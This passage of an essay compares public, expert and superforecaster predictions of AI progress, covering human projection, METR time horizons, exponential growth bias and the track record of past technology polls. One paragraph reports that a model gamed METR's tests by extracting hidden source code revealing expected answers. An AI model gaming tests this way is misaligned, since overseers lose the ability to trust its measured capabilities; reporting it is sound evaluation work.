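Inattention to AI would explain why the public's average rating of its importance barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while superforecasters raised theirs considerably. People who don't follow AI have little reason to change their minds when a better model comes out. LEAP's public panel is unusually diligent, so carelessness probably doesn't explain its caution, but diligent people can still know little about recent AI.

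An analogy can also cause inattention. *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002) reports three studies in which people who already knew more learned less about a new product. They were able to learn more, but they paid less attention to the new information. Someone who has used computers for thirty years and thinks of AI as one more program might ignore news about it for the same reason. In that case, we couldn't treat inattention and comparison with earlier technologies as separate explanations.

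Some experts on LEAP's panel distrust what AI companies say. One wrote that Elon Musk had been promising autonomous driving "for ages" and that the results were always worse than he said. This argument also draws on the past, but it relies on a record of promises rather than a comparison between technologies. It could lead someone to doubt a company's claims about AI even if they thought the technology was unlike anything before it.

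LEAP's public panel gave slightly more weight than experts did to the rapid scenario, the closest to what company leaders predict, but was more cautious than experts about less dramatic developments. Distrust of AI companies doesn't explain this pattern well, though it may still matter for some people. If it were the main reason for the public's caution, people should be most skeptical of the forecasts closest to the companies' claims.

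Caution can also come from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose a person can think of 20 technologies that were supposed to transform office work, and 3 of them did so within ten years. A 15 percent chance for the next one would be a reasonable starting point. Using 20 cases is better than relying on one, but the estimate still depends on which technologies the person counts. Counting only software, for example, might give a much higher figure.

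On LEAP's question about AI-discovered drugs, experts forecast a smaller share of sales for 2027 than the public did. One expert explained that US drug approval typically takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have entered the last phase of trials. Knowing this history probably made experts more cautious than the public. If the public's caution on other questions came mainly from careful use of base rates, we would expect people to be cautious here too, although many may not know how long drug approval takes.

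An experiment with three groups could help show whether people base their forecasts about AI on base rates or on single analogies. Researchers would remind one group of a technology that spread quickly, remind another of one that stalled, and show the third a long list with both kinds. People who already rely on a broad base rate should give similar forecasts in all three groups, while people who rely on whatever comes to mind should be swayed by the single example. Asking everyone a few factual questions about current AI would also show whether the least informed people are the most cautious.

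## How people judge what AI can do now and how fast it will improve

To forecast what AI will do, people need a view of what it can do now and how fast it will improve, as well as a comparison with earlier technologies. If two people expect AI to improve equally fast, the one who thinks it can barely write a working program will expect it to take longer to replace programmers than the one who thinks it already does a day's work unaided.

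### Judging AI by what people find hard

Early versions of ChatGPT passed a business school course but miscounted the letters in "strawberry". In a person, the second result would cast doubt on the first. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the habit of judging AI this way "human projection". In their model, a person's estimate of how hard a task is for AI is a weighted average:

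$$\text{perceived difficulty} = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

Here $\delta_H$ is how hard the task is for humans, $\delta_A$ is how hard it really is for AI, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person projects. Suppose we measure difficulty by failure rate, and 80 percent of people fail a problem that AI fails 20 percent of the time. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 will expect AI to fail it half the time.

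To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to adults and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The adults got 67 percent right and ChatGPT 82 percent. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard, and a question's difficulty for people explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

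The researchers then paid 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on these questions, and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who had failed a question, the estimated chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to differ from a person, but they greatly underestimated how much.

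Participants also saw how ChatGPT had done on a second question before revising their estimate for the first. They lowered their estimate more if ChatGPT had failed an easy question than a hard one, and raised it more if ChatGPT had solved a hard question than an easy one. But ChatGPT's mistakes on easy questions were no better evidence of low ability than its mistakes on hard ones. The same reasoning is sensible with students, since one who can't add is unlikely to know calculus.

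People who assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for AI as for humans can forecast advances too late or too early. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount letters may decide that it is decades away from doing mathematical research. If the chatbot passes a law exam, they may instead expect a robot to fold laundry within a year or two, because people find laundry much easier than law.

The German survey partly fits this, because the public was more confident that AI would drive cars, which most adults can do, than that it would diagnose illnesses, which takes people years to learn. However, driverless cars also get a lot of news coverage, which could produce the same ranking without any projection.

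### How people learn from AI's answers

Most people form their view of AI from a few answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 sets of test tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

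For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They saw no reason to revise it for an arithmetic question after a correct answer about a television sitcom. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A statistical model trained on the survey predicted a 46 percent chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one.

People could also trust a model too much after a right answer. Those who saw Llama-2, an open language model, solve a problem about household saving became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. Of the eight models the researchers compared, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a mistake was no worse than a missed opportunity, and worst when users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99 percent sure it was right. Scores in the second comparison ranged only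 from 0.379 to 0.392, so GPT-4 was only slightly behind the other models.

Mistakes that no person would make are especially damaging to people's opinion of an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some failed answers from a real parenting-advice chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. The failed answers were all equally useless, but some were more like mistakes a person would make. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, explaining where to install the seat is a more human mistake than talking about baby food. Among parents who saw the more human mistakes, 49 percent later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the stranger ones.

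This may help explain why some people's view of AI lags behind the technology. A person who tried a chatbot in 2023, got an absurd answer and never went back would still start from that answer when judging AI in 2026. Nobody seems to have tested whether such people predict later dates for advances in AI.

People may also give a machine less credit than a human for a good record. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people saw identical sequences of correct and incorrect predictions, which the researchers attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human.

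The way a company presents its AI also affects how much people rely on it. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI. The AI got 66 percent right on both types of problem, while people got 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

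### What people think AI can already do

Surveys seldom ask the public whether AI can already do a particular task, but some have asked whether it can feel. Anthis and colleagues found in 2023 that about one in five American adults thought some AI was already sentient. Experts agree that no such AI exists, according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026).

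Believing that an AI has feelings can change what else people think it can do. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. People who read that it was sentient also judged it to be more autonomous. Reading that it was autonomous had a weaker effect on how sentient they judged it to be. People might therefore overestimate how well a chatbot that sounds hurt or pleased can run a project by itself.

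Even well-informed people could disagree about what AI can do now, because its abilities are so uneven. One common yardstick is the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR hires skilled professionals and times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent success might take much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a professional two hours.

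The time-horizon method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, which looks a lot like projecting human difficulty onto AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, human time barely predicted how hard a task was for AI. For shorter and longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. So people are right to expect that, among long software tasks, AI will struggle more with those that take a person longer.

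By November 2026, leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Work that depends on judgment went much worse. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

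People can therefore cite evidence from the same month to argue either that AI can't yet be trusted with a day's work or that it can do a week's work. Which claim is right depends on the kind of work.

### How people misjudge repeated doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a steadily doubling quantity becomes. If a quantity starts at $Q_0$ and doubles every $d$ years, then after $t$ years it is

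$$Q(t) = Q_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

A quantity that doubles ten times grows to 1,024 times its starting size. Someone who assumes it grows by the same amount each time, from 1 to 2 to 3, will expect it to be 11 times as large.

In the classic study *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people an invented pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In such tasks, often two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. The error grew with the rate of growth, and it occurred with graphs as well as numbers. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with things that grow improved people's estimates.

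Later studies found the same bias with money and disease, but not in everyone. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Life-Cycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) estimated that about a third of Americans ignore compounding completely when they judge how savings grow. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans tended to think of the virus's growth as linear. Warning people about the bias reduced it, unlike in Wagenaar and Sagaria's study.

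How well people judge exponential growth also depends on how the question is asked. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told people how fast a disease was spreading and asked what slowing it down would achieve. Most people greatly underestimated how many cases this would prevent. When the question was how much time it would gain, the median answer was correct. Most AI surveys ask for a date, which may reduce respondents' tendency to underestimate exponential growth. But Schonger and Sele gave people the growth rate, while people forecasting AI usually have to guess it.

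### The public's date for eight-hour tasks

In spring 2026, LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median answers were 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The number of doublings needed to get from there to eight hours is

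$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{8}{1.5}\right) \approx 2.4$$

Dividing the time until each group's date by 2.4 gives the doubling time that the date implies. If we take the middle of each year, the doubling time is about four and a half years for the public, 21 months for the experts and 11 months for the superforecasters.

The groups were much closer on the near future. LEAP also asked how long the best 80 percent horizon would be at the end of 2026, and the public's median was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. At the rate the public forecast, the horizon would double in a little over eight months. The table shows when each group's forecast for 2026 would reach eight hours if extended, either by adding the same number of hours in each later period or by multiplying by the same factor.

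| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, if hours are added | Eight hours, if hours are multiplied | Actual forecast for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2029 | 2027 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |

Exponential growth bias in its simplest form can't explain the public's answer. A straight line through the public's own forecast for 2026 gives 2029, eight years earlier than the public's date. Even the experts' date is later than a straight line would give. All three groups' answers imply that progress will slow down after 2026, and the public's imply that it will slow so much that the next doubling after 3 hours would take more than seven years.

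These are medians of separate answers, though, so few individuals may hold both views. Suppose one person expects 2 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037, a second expects 3 hours and then 8 in 2045, and a third expects 5 hours and then 8 in 2029. The medians are 3 hours and 2037, but nobody gave that pair of answers. To find out whether individuals expect a slowdown, the institute would have to compare each person's two forecasts.

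Respondents may also have agreed about 2026 partly because of numerical anchoring. If they saw the current value of 1.5 hours, it may have pulled their forecasts for 2026 together, but it would have helped them less in forecasting a date.

People may also have assumed steady progress over a longer period. METR's data go back to 2019, when models could do only tasks that take a person seconds. A straight line from 2019 to 1.5 hours in 2026 rises by about 12 minutes a year and reaches eight hours in the late 2050s. The public's estimate of 2037 falls between that date and the one given by a straight line through recent progress, so some people may well have underestimated exponential growth because they thought of AI's past progress as slow and steady.

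Another possibility is that "eight hours" sounds like a full working day. People who read the question as asking when AI will replace a programmer would sensibly give a later date for that than for a test score.

### Has AI reached eight hours?

The public's forecast for the end of 2026 proved too low before the survey closed. On May 8, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent success for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR publishes results some time after it gets access to a model, so its record moves in jumps, and this one does not mean that AI's abilities doubled in those 18 days.

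*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated METR's measurements on November 20, 2026. Faisal reports a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is far more than eight hours, and puts the recent pace at one doubling every 3.6 months. But METR's best-known figures are for 50 percent success, and LEAP asked about 80 percent. If the working week is for 80 percent success, AI has already passed the eight-hour mark.

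If it refers to 50 percent, we can only estimate the horizon at 80 percent. In early 2026 the longest horizon at 50 percent success was around 12 hours, about eight times the 1.5 hours at 80 percent. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour week at 50 percent corresponds to about five hours at 80 percent. A second estimate starts from Mythos Preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes and doubles it every 3.6 months, which gives about 11 hours by late November. So AI has probably reached eight hours at 80 percent success or come close. Even if the horizon is only five hours, it would reach eight in under three months at the recent pace.

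That would make the public's date about ten years too late and the experts' about three. The superforecasters did best, but they too seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

People who understand exponential growth have made the same mistake. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at 50 percent success would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but Cotra had raised the forecast in case progress was speeding up. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. Cotra had underestimated the rate of growth, as the horizon was doubling faster than before.

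The measurements are rough. METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had few tasks that long. Even after it expanded its set of tasks in January, it had only 31 that took eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

Models also cheat on tests by exploiting flaws in them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, did this more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

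Errors like these have only a small effect on the date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months it would move the date for an eight-hour horizon by about four months, which is small compared with the gap between 2026 and 2037.

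ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

### When caution is reasonable

Nothing doubles forever, so it is reasonable to expect growth to slow at some point. In its early stages, though, growth that will level off looks almost exactly like growth that won't. METR argues that a leveling curve fits its data poorly because time horizons have shown no sign of slowing, and adds that small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. This sensitivity also means that the data can't be used to predict when a slowdown will come.

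There are reasons to expect progress to slow. Much of AI companies' recent gains in coding and mathematics have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from whether it succeeded. This works best where a computer can check the answer, and companies can increase spending on it quickly only while it is a small part of their budget. Fithian's results also suggest caution, because tasks that take people two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Models moved through that range easily, so anyone who projected the same pace onto longer tasks would have expected too much. In 2026, however, models were well beyond that range, and the length of the tasks they could complete was still doubling quickly.

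The public's caution looks more reasonable for ordinary work than for the tasks METR tests. Those tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. METR also compares AI with someone new to a project, and an employee who knows the project could do the same work faster.

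Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared AI's performance in practice at OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's horizon that others had derived from a general index of AI ability. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

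A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's estimates in about a year and a half. But Naam found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the gap was widening. At one doubling a year, horizons on real work would take about five years to reach today's estimates, and at the pace implied by the public's answer, more than twenty.

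## How accurate the public has been about earlier technologies

Most public forecasts about AI are for years still to come. Polls about earlier technologies go back to the 1940s, and many of the forecast dates have passed, so we can compare what people expected with what happened.

### What Americans in 1998 expected of 2025

In 1998, Gallup and *USA Today* telephoned 1,055 Americans and asked them what life would be like in 2025. The percentages below come from Evans and Saad's *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, and the last column compares the predictions with the world at the end of 2025.

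| By 2025 | Expected it | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A deadly new disease | 76% | Yes |
| A Black president | 69% | Yes |
| A woman president | 66% | No |
| People routinely living to 100 | 61% | No |
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | No |
| A cure for cancer | 59% | No |
| Online shopping replacing stores | 56% | Unclear: it grew enormously, but stores still make most sales |
| Widespread remote work | 52% | Unclear: it depends on what counts as widespread |
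| Mass transit largely replacing cars | 38% | No |
| Space travel for ordinary people | 29% | No |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | No |

Nine of these eleven items are clear enough to score. If we treat the share of people who expected each event as a probability, their Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) is

$$\frac{0.24^2+0.31^2+0.66^2+0.61^2+0.60^2+0.59^2+0.38^2+0.29^2+0.26^2}{9}\approx 0.22$$

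The public scored 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent for every event. But only two of the nine events happened, so predicting that none would happen would also have scored 0.22.

Medicine accounts for more than half of the total error. The three medical items score 0.36, and the other six score 0.15. The same people were too pessimistic about other things. For example, 57 percent expected more crime, but American crime rates fell. So general optimism doesn't explain why they expected too much of medicine.

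This score is rough because the share of people who say yes isn't really a probability. People can say yes to anything they think is more likely than not. A simpler measure is the share of the nine items that each person got right. The average was roughly 56 percent, counting "no opinion" as a no.

Nine items are also too few for a stable score. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, the same answers would have scored 0.18. The score also depends on which items are included, and adding three more lowers it to 0.20. According to Evans and Saad, 48 percent expected a nuclear strike and 34 percent expected most people to be self-employed, neither of which happened. iHeart's *What Americans In 1998 Got Right With Predictions For 2025* (2025) reports that 74 percent expected gay marriage, which became legal nationwide in 2015.

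The poll is therefore weak evidence that the public can forecast 27 years ahead, but better evidence that people expected too much of medicine.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer comparison for AI because they depend on it. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2019) reports on 15 online surveys from June 2014 to January 2019, in which 18,970 people in 128 countries estimated the year when most cars in their own country would be able to drive themselves. The median answer was 2030. A quarter of respondents wrongly said 2025 or earlier.

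The table shows six of the surveys.

| Survey | Median year | Said 2020 | Said 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 2030 | 18% | 16% |
| March 2015 | 2030 | 22% | 19% |
| May 2016 | 2030 | 15% | 20% |
| June 2017 | 2030 | 9% | 22% |
| April 2018 | 2035 | 5% | 22% |
| December 2018 | 2030 | 3% | 26% |

The median answer was 2030 in both 2014 and late 2018, so the typical expected wait fell from 16 years to about 11. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the public moderated its expectations. This is true of the people who would once have said 2020, but by late 2018 that date had become almost impossible. Among the 5,237 people who gave a year in at least two surveys, 39 percent moved their date later and 35 percent moved it earlier.

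Respondents also favored round years. As fewer of them chose 2020, more chose 2030, which may mean that many were just picking the next round year that still seemed far enough away.

The median forecast, that most cars will be able to drive themselves by 2030, will almost certainly prove too early. Americans keep their cars for so long that even if every new car sold from 2027 could drive itself, most cars on the road in 2030 would still be older models. Bazilinskyy and colleagues illustrate how slowly new features spread with electronic stability control, which carmakers introduced in 1995 and which took 20 years to reach most registered vehicles in the United States.

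Respondents may have been thinking of when driverless cars would first appear. In a 2014 survey by Underwood, cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles gave a median estimate of 2030 for when fully automated cars would first go on sale in the United States. The public gave the same year for when most cars would have the technology. Most of the 15 surveys also never defined "fully automatically", so some people may have had in mind a system such as Tesla's Autopilot, which needs a driver's attention.

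People predict much more accurately when asked only whether driverless cars will exist. In Ipsos' *American Forecast for 2030* (2017), 79 percent of Americans aged 55 and over expected driverless cars to be available by 2030. People can already hail one in several American cities.

Carmakers made the same mistake as the public. In 2013 Nissan announced fully automated cars for 2020 and later moved the date to 2022, while BMW and Ford promised theirs for 2021. Respondents who had heard of Google's driverless car or Tesla's Autopilot predicted earlier dates for automated cars than those who hadn't, so some of the public's optimism probably came from news about the technology rather than from comparisons with earlier technologies.

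A small group of engineers was more cautious. The median answer among 38 students and staff at a technical university in the Netherlands was 2040, compared with 2028 among the 113 Dutch respondents to the online surveys. Neither group is a good sample. The online respondents were people who do small tasks for pay, about 69 percent of them were men, and by the last survey 41 percent lived in Venezuela. But the share who said 2020 fell in each of the countries the researchers checked, so the changing mix of countries doesn't explain the overall decline.

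### Robots that do the housework

A 2012 Eurobarometer survey asked people across the European Union when robots doing housework would become commonplace. Its sample was much better than the driverless-car survey's. Interviewers visited 26,751 people at home in 27 countries, according to TNS Opinion & Social's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), and the European Commission's *Eurobarometer 77.1* (2013) describes a random sample in each country.

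TheJournal.ie's *Average European believes robot housework still over 20 years away* reports that only 8 percent of Europeans expected robots to be doing household chores within five years, while 30 percent thought it would take more than 20. The headline is misleading because that 30 percent is a minority. Unless a great many people had no opinion, the median answer must have been 20 years or less.

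In 2012, people in European countries with favorable views of robots tended to say that robots would commonly do housework in about ten years, or around 2022, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012). Whether they were right depends on what counts as housework. Robot vacuum cleaners were already on sale in 2012, and some European homes now have one, but robots that hang out the washing are still rare everywhere. The people who said five years were wrong, because robots were not commonly doing housework in 2017. The answer "more than 20 years" can't be judged until 2032.

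Denmark was among the countries most favorable to robots, and 27 percent of Danes expected robots to do household chores within five years. In Lithuania, 47 percent thought it would take more than 20 years. So far, the Lithuanians seem to have been closer. Liking robots may have made Danes expect them sooner, or Danes may have already seen more robot vacuums and counted them as robots doing chores. The second explanation would fit the hypothesis that people base their forecasts on machines they know, but only 12 percent of Europeans had ever used a robot at home or at work, so most had no such experience to draw on.

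Other robot polls are too vague to score. In a Brookings Institution survey, 13 percent of respondents expected robots to become "very common" over the next five years, 32 percent "somewhat common" and 26 percent "not very common". Another 29 percent didn't know or didn't answer. Five years later, someone who owns a robot vacuum and someone who doesn't could disagree about which answer was right, even if they lived on the same street.

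### From the Moon landing to the male pill

In 1949, Gallup asked Americans whether people would reach the Moon within 50 years, and 15 percent said yes. The first landing came 20 years later. Treated as a probability, that 15 percent has a Brier score of 0.72, far worse than the public's score on any item in the 1998 poll. The share who said yes more than doubled within six years, according to Roper Center's *Polls of Future Past* (2015), and in 1959, after the first satellites, more than half of Americans expected a landing within 20 years.

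The same article has figures for several other forecasts whose dates have passed:

| Asked in | Forecast | Years ahead | Expected it | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | People reach the Moon | 50 | 15% | Yes, after 20 years |
| 1965 | A cure for the common cold | 20 | 48% | No |
| 1989 | A cure for the common cold | 11 | 23% | No |
| 1996 | A male birth-control pill | 10 | 80% | No |
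| 1996 | Weight control by manipulating the "fat gene" | 10 | 58% | No |
| 1999 | Wireless computers and telephones | 21 | 63% | Yes |

These six forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time. I wouldn't read much into that score, because the Roper Center picked these polls to illustrate how expectations and reality can differ. The medical pattern is harder to dismiss because, in polls from three different decades, large shares of the public expected medical advances that didn't come, as in the 1998 poll. The exception is the common cold, which people became much more doubtful about after the first deadline passed.

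People may have expected a cure for cancer because antibiotics and vaccines had worked against other diseases, but the pollsters didn't ask for their reasons. If that was their reasoning, they were wrong to generalize from the earlier technologies, because cancer is many diseases and no single drug works against all of them.

The public was more accurate in a second poll from 1949. Gallup found that 62 percent of Americans thought television would someday replace radio in the home, although only 6 percent had a television at home. Television did roughly replace radio in the evenings, though people still listen to the radio. Television was easier to compare with radio than a trip to the Moon was to compare with anything. However, 44 percent of Americans had already seen a television program, so many of them could judge television directly.

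### How accurate experts have been

To judge whether the public's record is poor, we need to compare it with the records of other forecasters. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust them. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations and NASA. Mullins's team could determine the outcomes of 435 forecasts.

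A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003, for instance. By this test, 37 percent of technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41 percent for population and 18 percent for the economy. The method mattered as well:

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded |
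|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in data | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends without data | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgment | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concludes that every method beat random guessing, but the data don't support this for expert judgment. Expert judgments succeeded less often than the 21 percent Mullins estimates for random guesses. The statistical test could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, so a non-significant result is not evidence that a method was better. Nearly all of the expert judgments also came from a single RAND study published in 1964, so they are a poor guide to experts in general.

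Experts did better in one review of past predictions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought were likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), judges rated about 45 percent of these predictions as accurate. The figure was about 80 percent in computers and communication, and 50 percent or less in every other field.

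Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* casts doubt on all such reviews. It found only a few systematic studies of long-range forecasts, each with serious limitations. A success rate means little if we don't know how hard the forecasts were. Open Philanthropy notes in a separate discussion of the 1967 list that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely the 100 innovations were. Some of the innovations, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also so vague that almost anything would fit.

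Accuracy scores also depend heavily on what counts as success. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated experts' 1990s forecasts about 2020 as 0.76 accurate on average, about twice the success rate that Mullins found for technology forecasts. But their judges rated how well each forecast matched the state of the technology, which is a more forgiving test than checking dates. Professional futurists seldom track their accuracy, and Hines (2009), in *How accurate are your forecasts*, admits that they often have no credible answer when clients ask about it.

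No study seems to have asked the public and experts the same long-range questions about technology and waited for the results. The fairest available comparison is between the things each group expected to happen. In the 1998 poll, a majority expected six of the nine clear items to happen. Two did, and neither was a technology. That is no better than the 37 percent of Mullins's technology forecasts that came true on time, even though the public only had to predict whether something would happen by 2025, not when. With so few items, the difference could easily be due to chance.

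Both the public and experts seem to forecast information technology better than physical technology or medicine. Kott and Perconti found this pattern in military forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why. The public was right about wireless telephones, partly right about online shopping and remote work, and wrong about cures.

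Computing may have been easier to predict because computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades. If so, there is some hope for forecasts of AI software, but less for forecasts of machines that cook or clean, because motors and batteries have improved far more slowly than chips.

### Do people overestimate the short run and underestimate the long run?

The futurist Roy Amara is usually credited with saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If that is true, forecasts of AI's effects are probably too high for 2030 and too low for 2050.

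Some evidence suggests that people expect new technologies too soon. People expected men to have a birth-control pill by 2006. Only a minority were so optimistic about self-driving cars and household robots. About one respondent in five expected most cars to drive themselves by 2020, and one in twelve expected robots to do the housework within five years, by 2017.

The second half of the saying, that people underestimate technology in the long run, fits the evidence less well. The Moon landing supports it, because in 1949 few people expected one even within 50 years. But in 1998 Americans expected far too much of medicine over the next 27 years, which ought to count as the long run. The saying has no fixed cutoff between the short run and the long run, so a defender can always argue that 27 years wasn't long enough.

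Mullins's results seem to count against both halves. Forecasts of ten years succeeded 34 percent of the time, those of 11 to 20 years 33 percent, and longer ones 36 percent. Events that happened were about as likely to come before the predicted date as after it, however long the forecast.

But these results are a weaker test than they look. The shortest forecasts covered ten years, so the results don't show how accurate two-year or five-year forecasts would be. The allowance for error also grew with the length of the forecast, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine for a 30-year one, so equal success rates don't mean equally precise dates.

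The average error includes only forecasts that eventually came true, because an event has to happen before anyone can say how many years off its forecast was. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis had come true at any date. A forecast of a permanent Moon base by 2000, for example, was too early but would not count toward the average. Some of the forecasts that failed to come true were about matters like economic growth, so not all of them were too optimistic. Still, leaving them out probably makes forecasters look less prone to expecting things too early than they were.

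By contrast, an earlier study by Fye and colleagues examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a significant effect on accuracy. Mullins, a co-author of the study, writes that it found forecasts of more than ten years less accurate than shorter ones.

People tend to expect a technology to become widespread sooner after it first works than it does. This narrower claim fits the polls better than Amara's saying. Robotaxis and robot vacuums both exist, as many people expected, but most cars still need a driver and most homes still have no robot. Online shopping is a milder case, since it succeeded without replacing stores. For AI, this would mean that the public is more likely to be right about whether a system will be able to do a job by 2036 than about whether most firms will use one for it. The medical forecasts don't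 fit even this claim, because the cures people expected never worked.

A better test would be to ask the same people about the same technology over several time spans, for example whether household robots will be common in 5, 15 and 40 years, and check their answers as each date arrives. Until somebody does that, I think the saying is better treated as a warning about hype than as a rule for correcting forecasts.

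### Choosing the questions and remembering the answers

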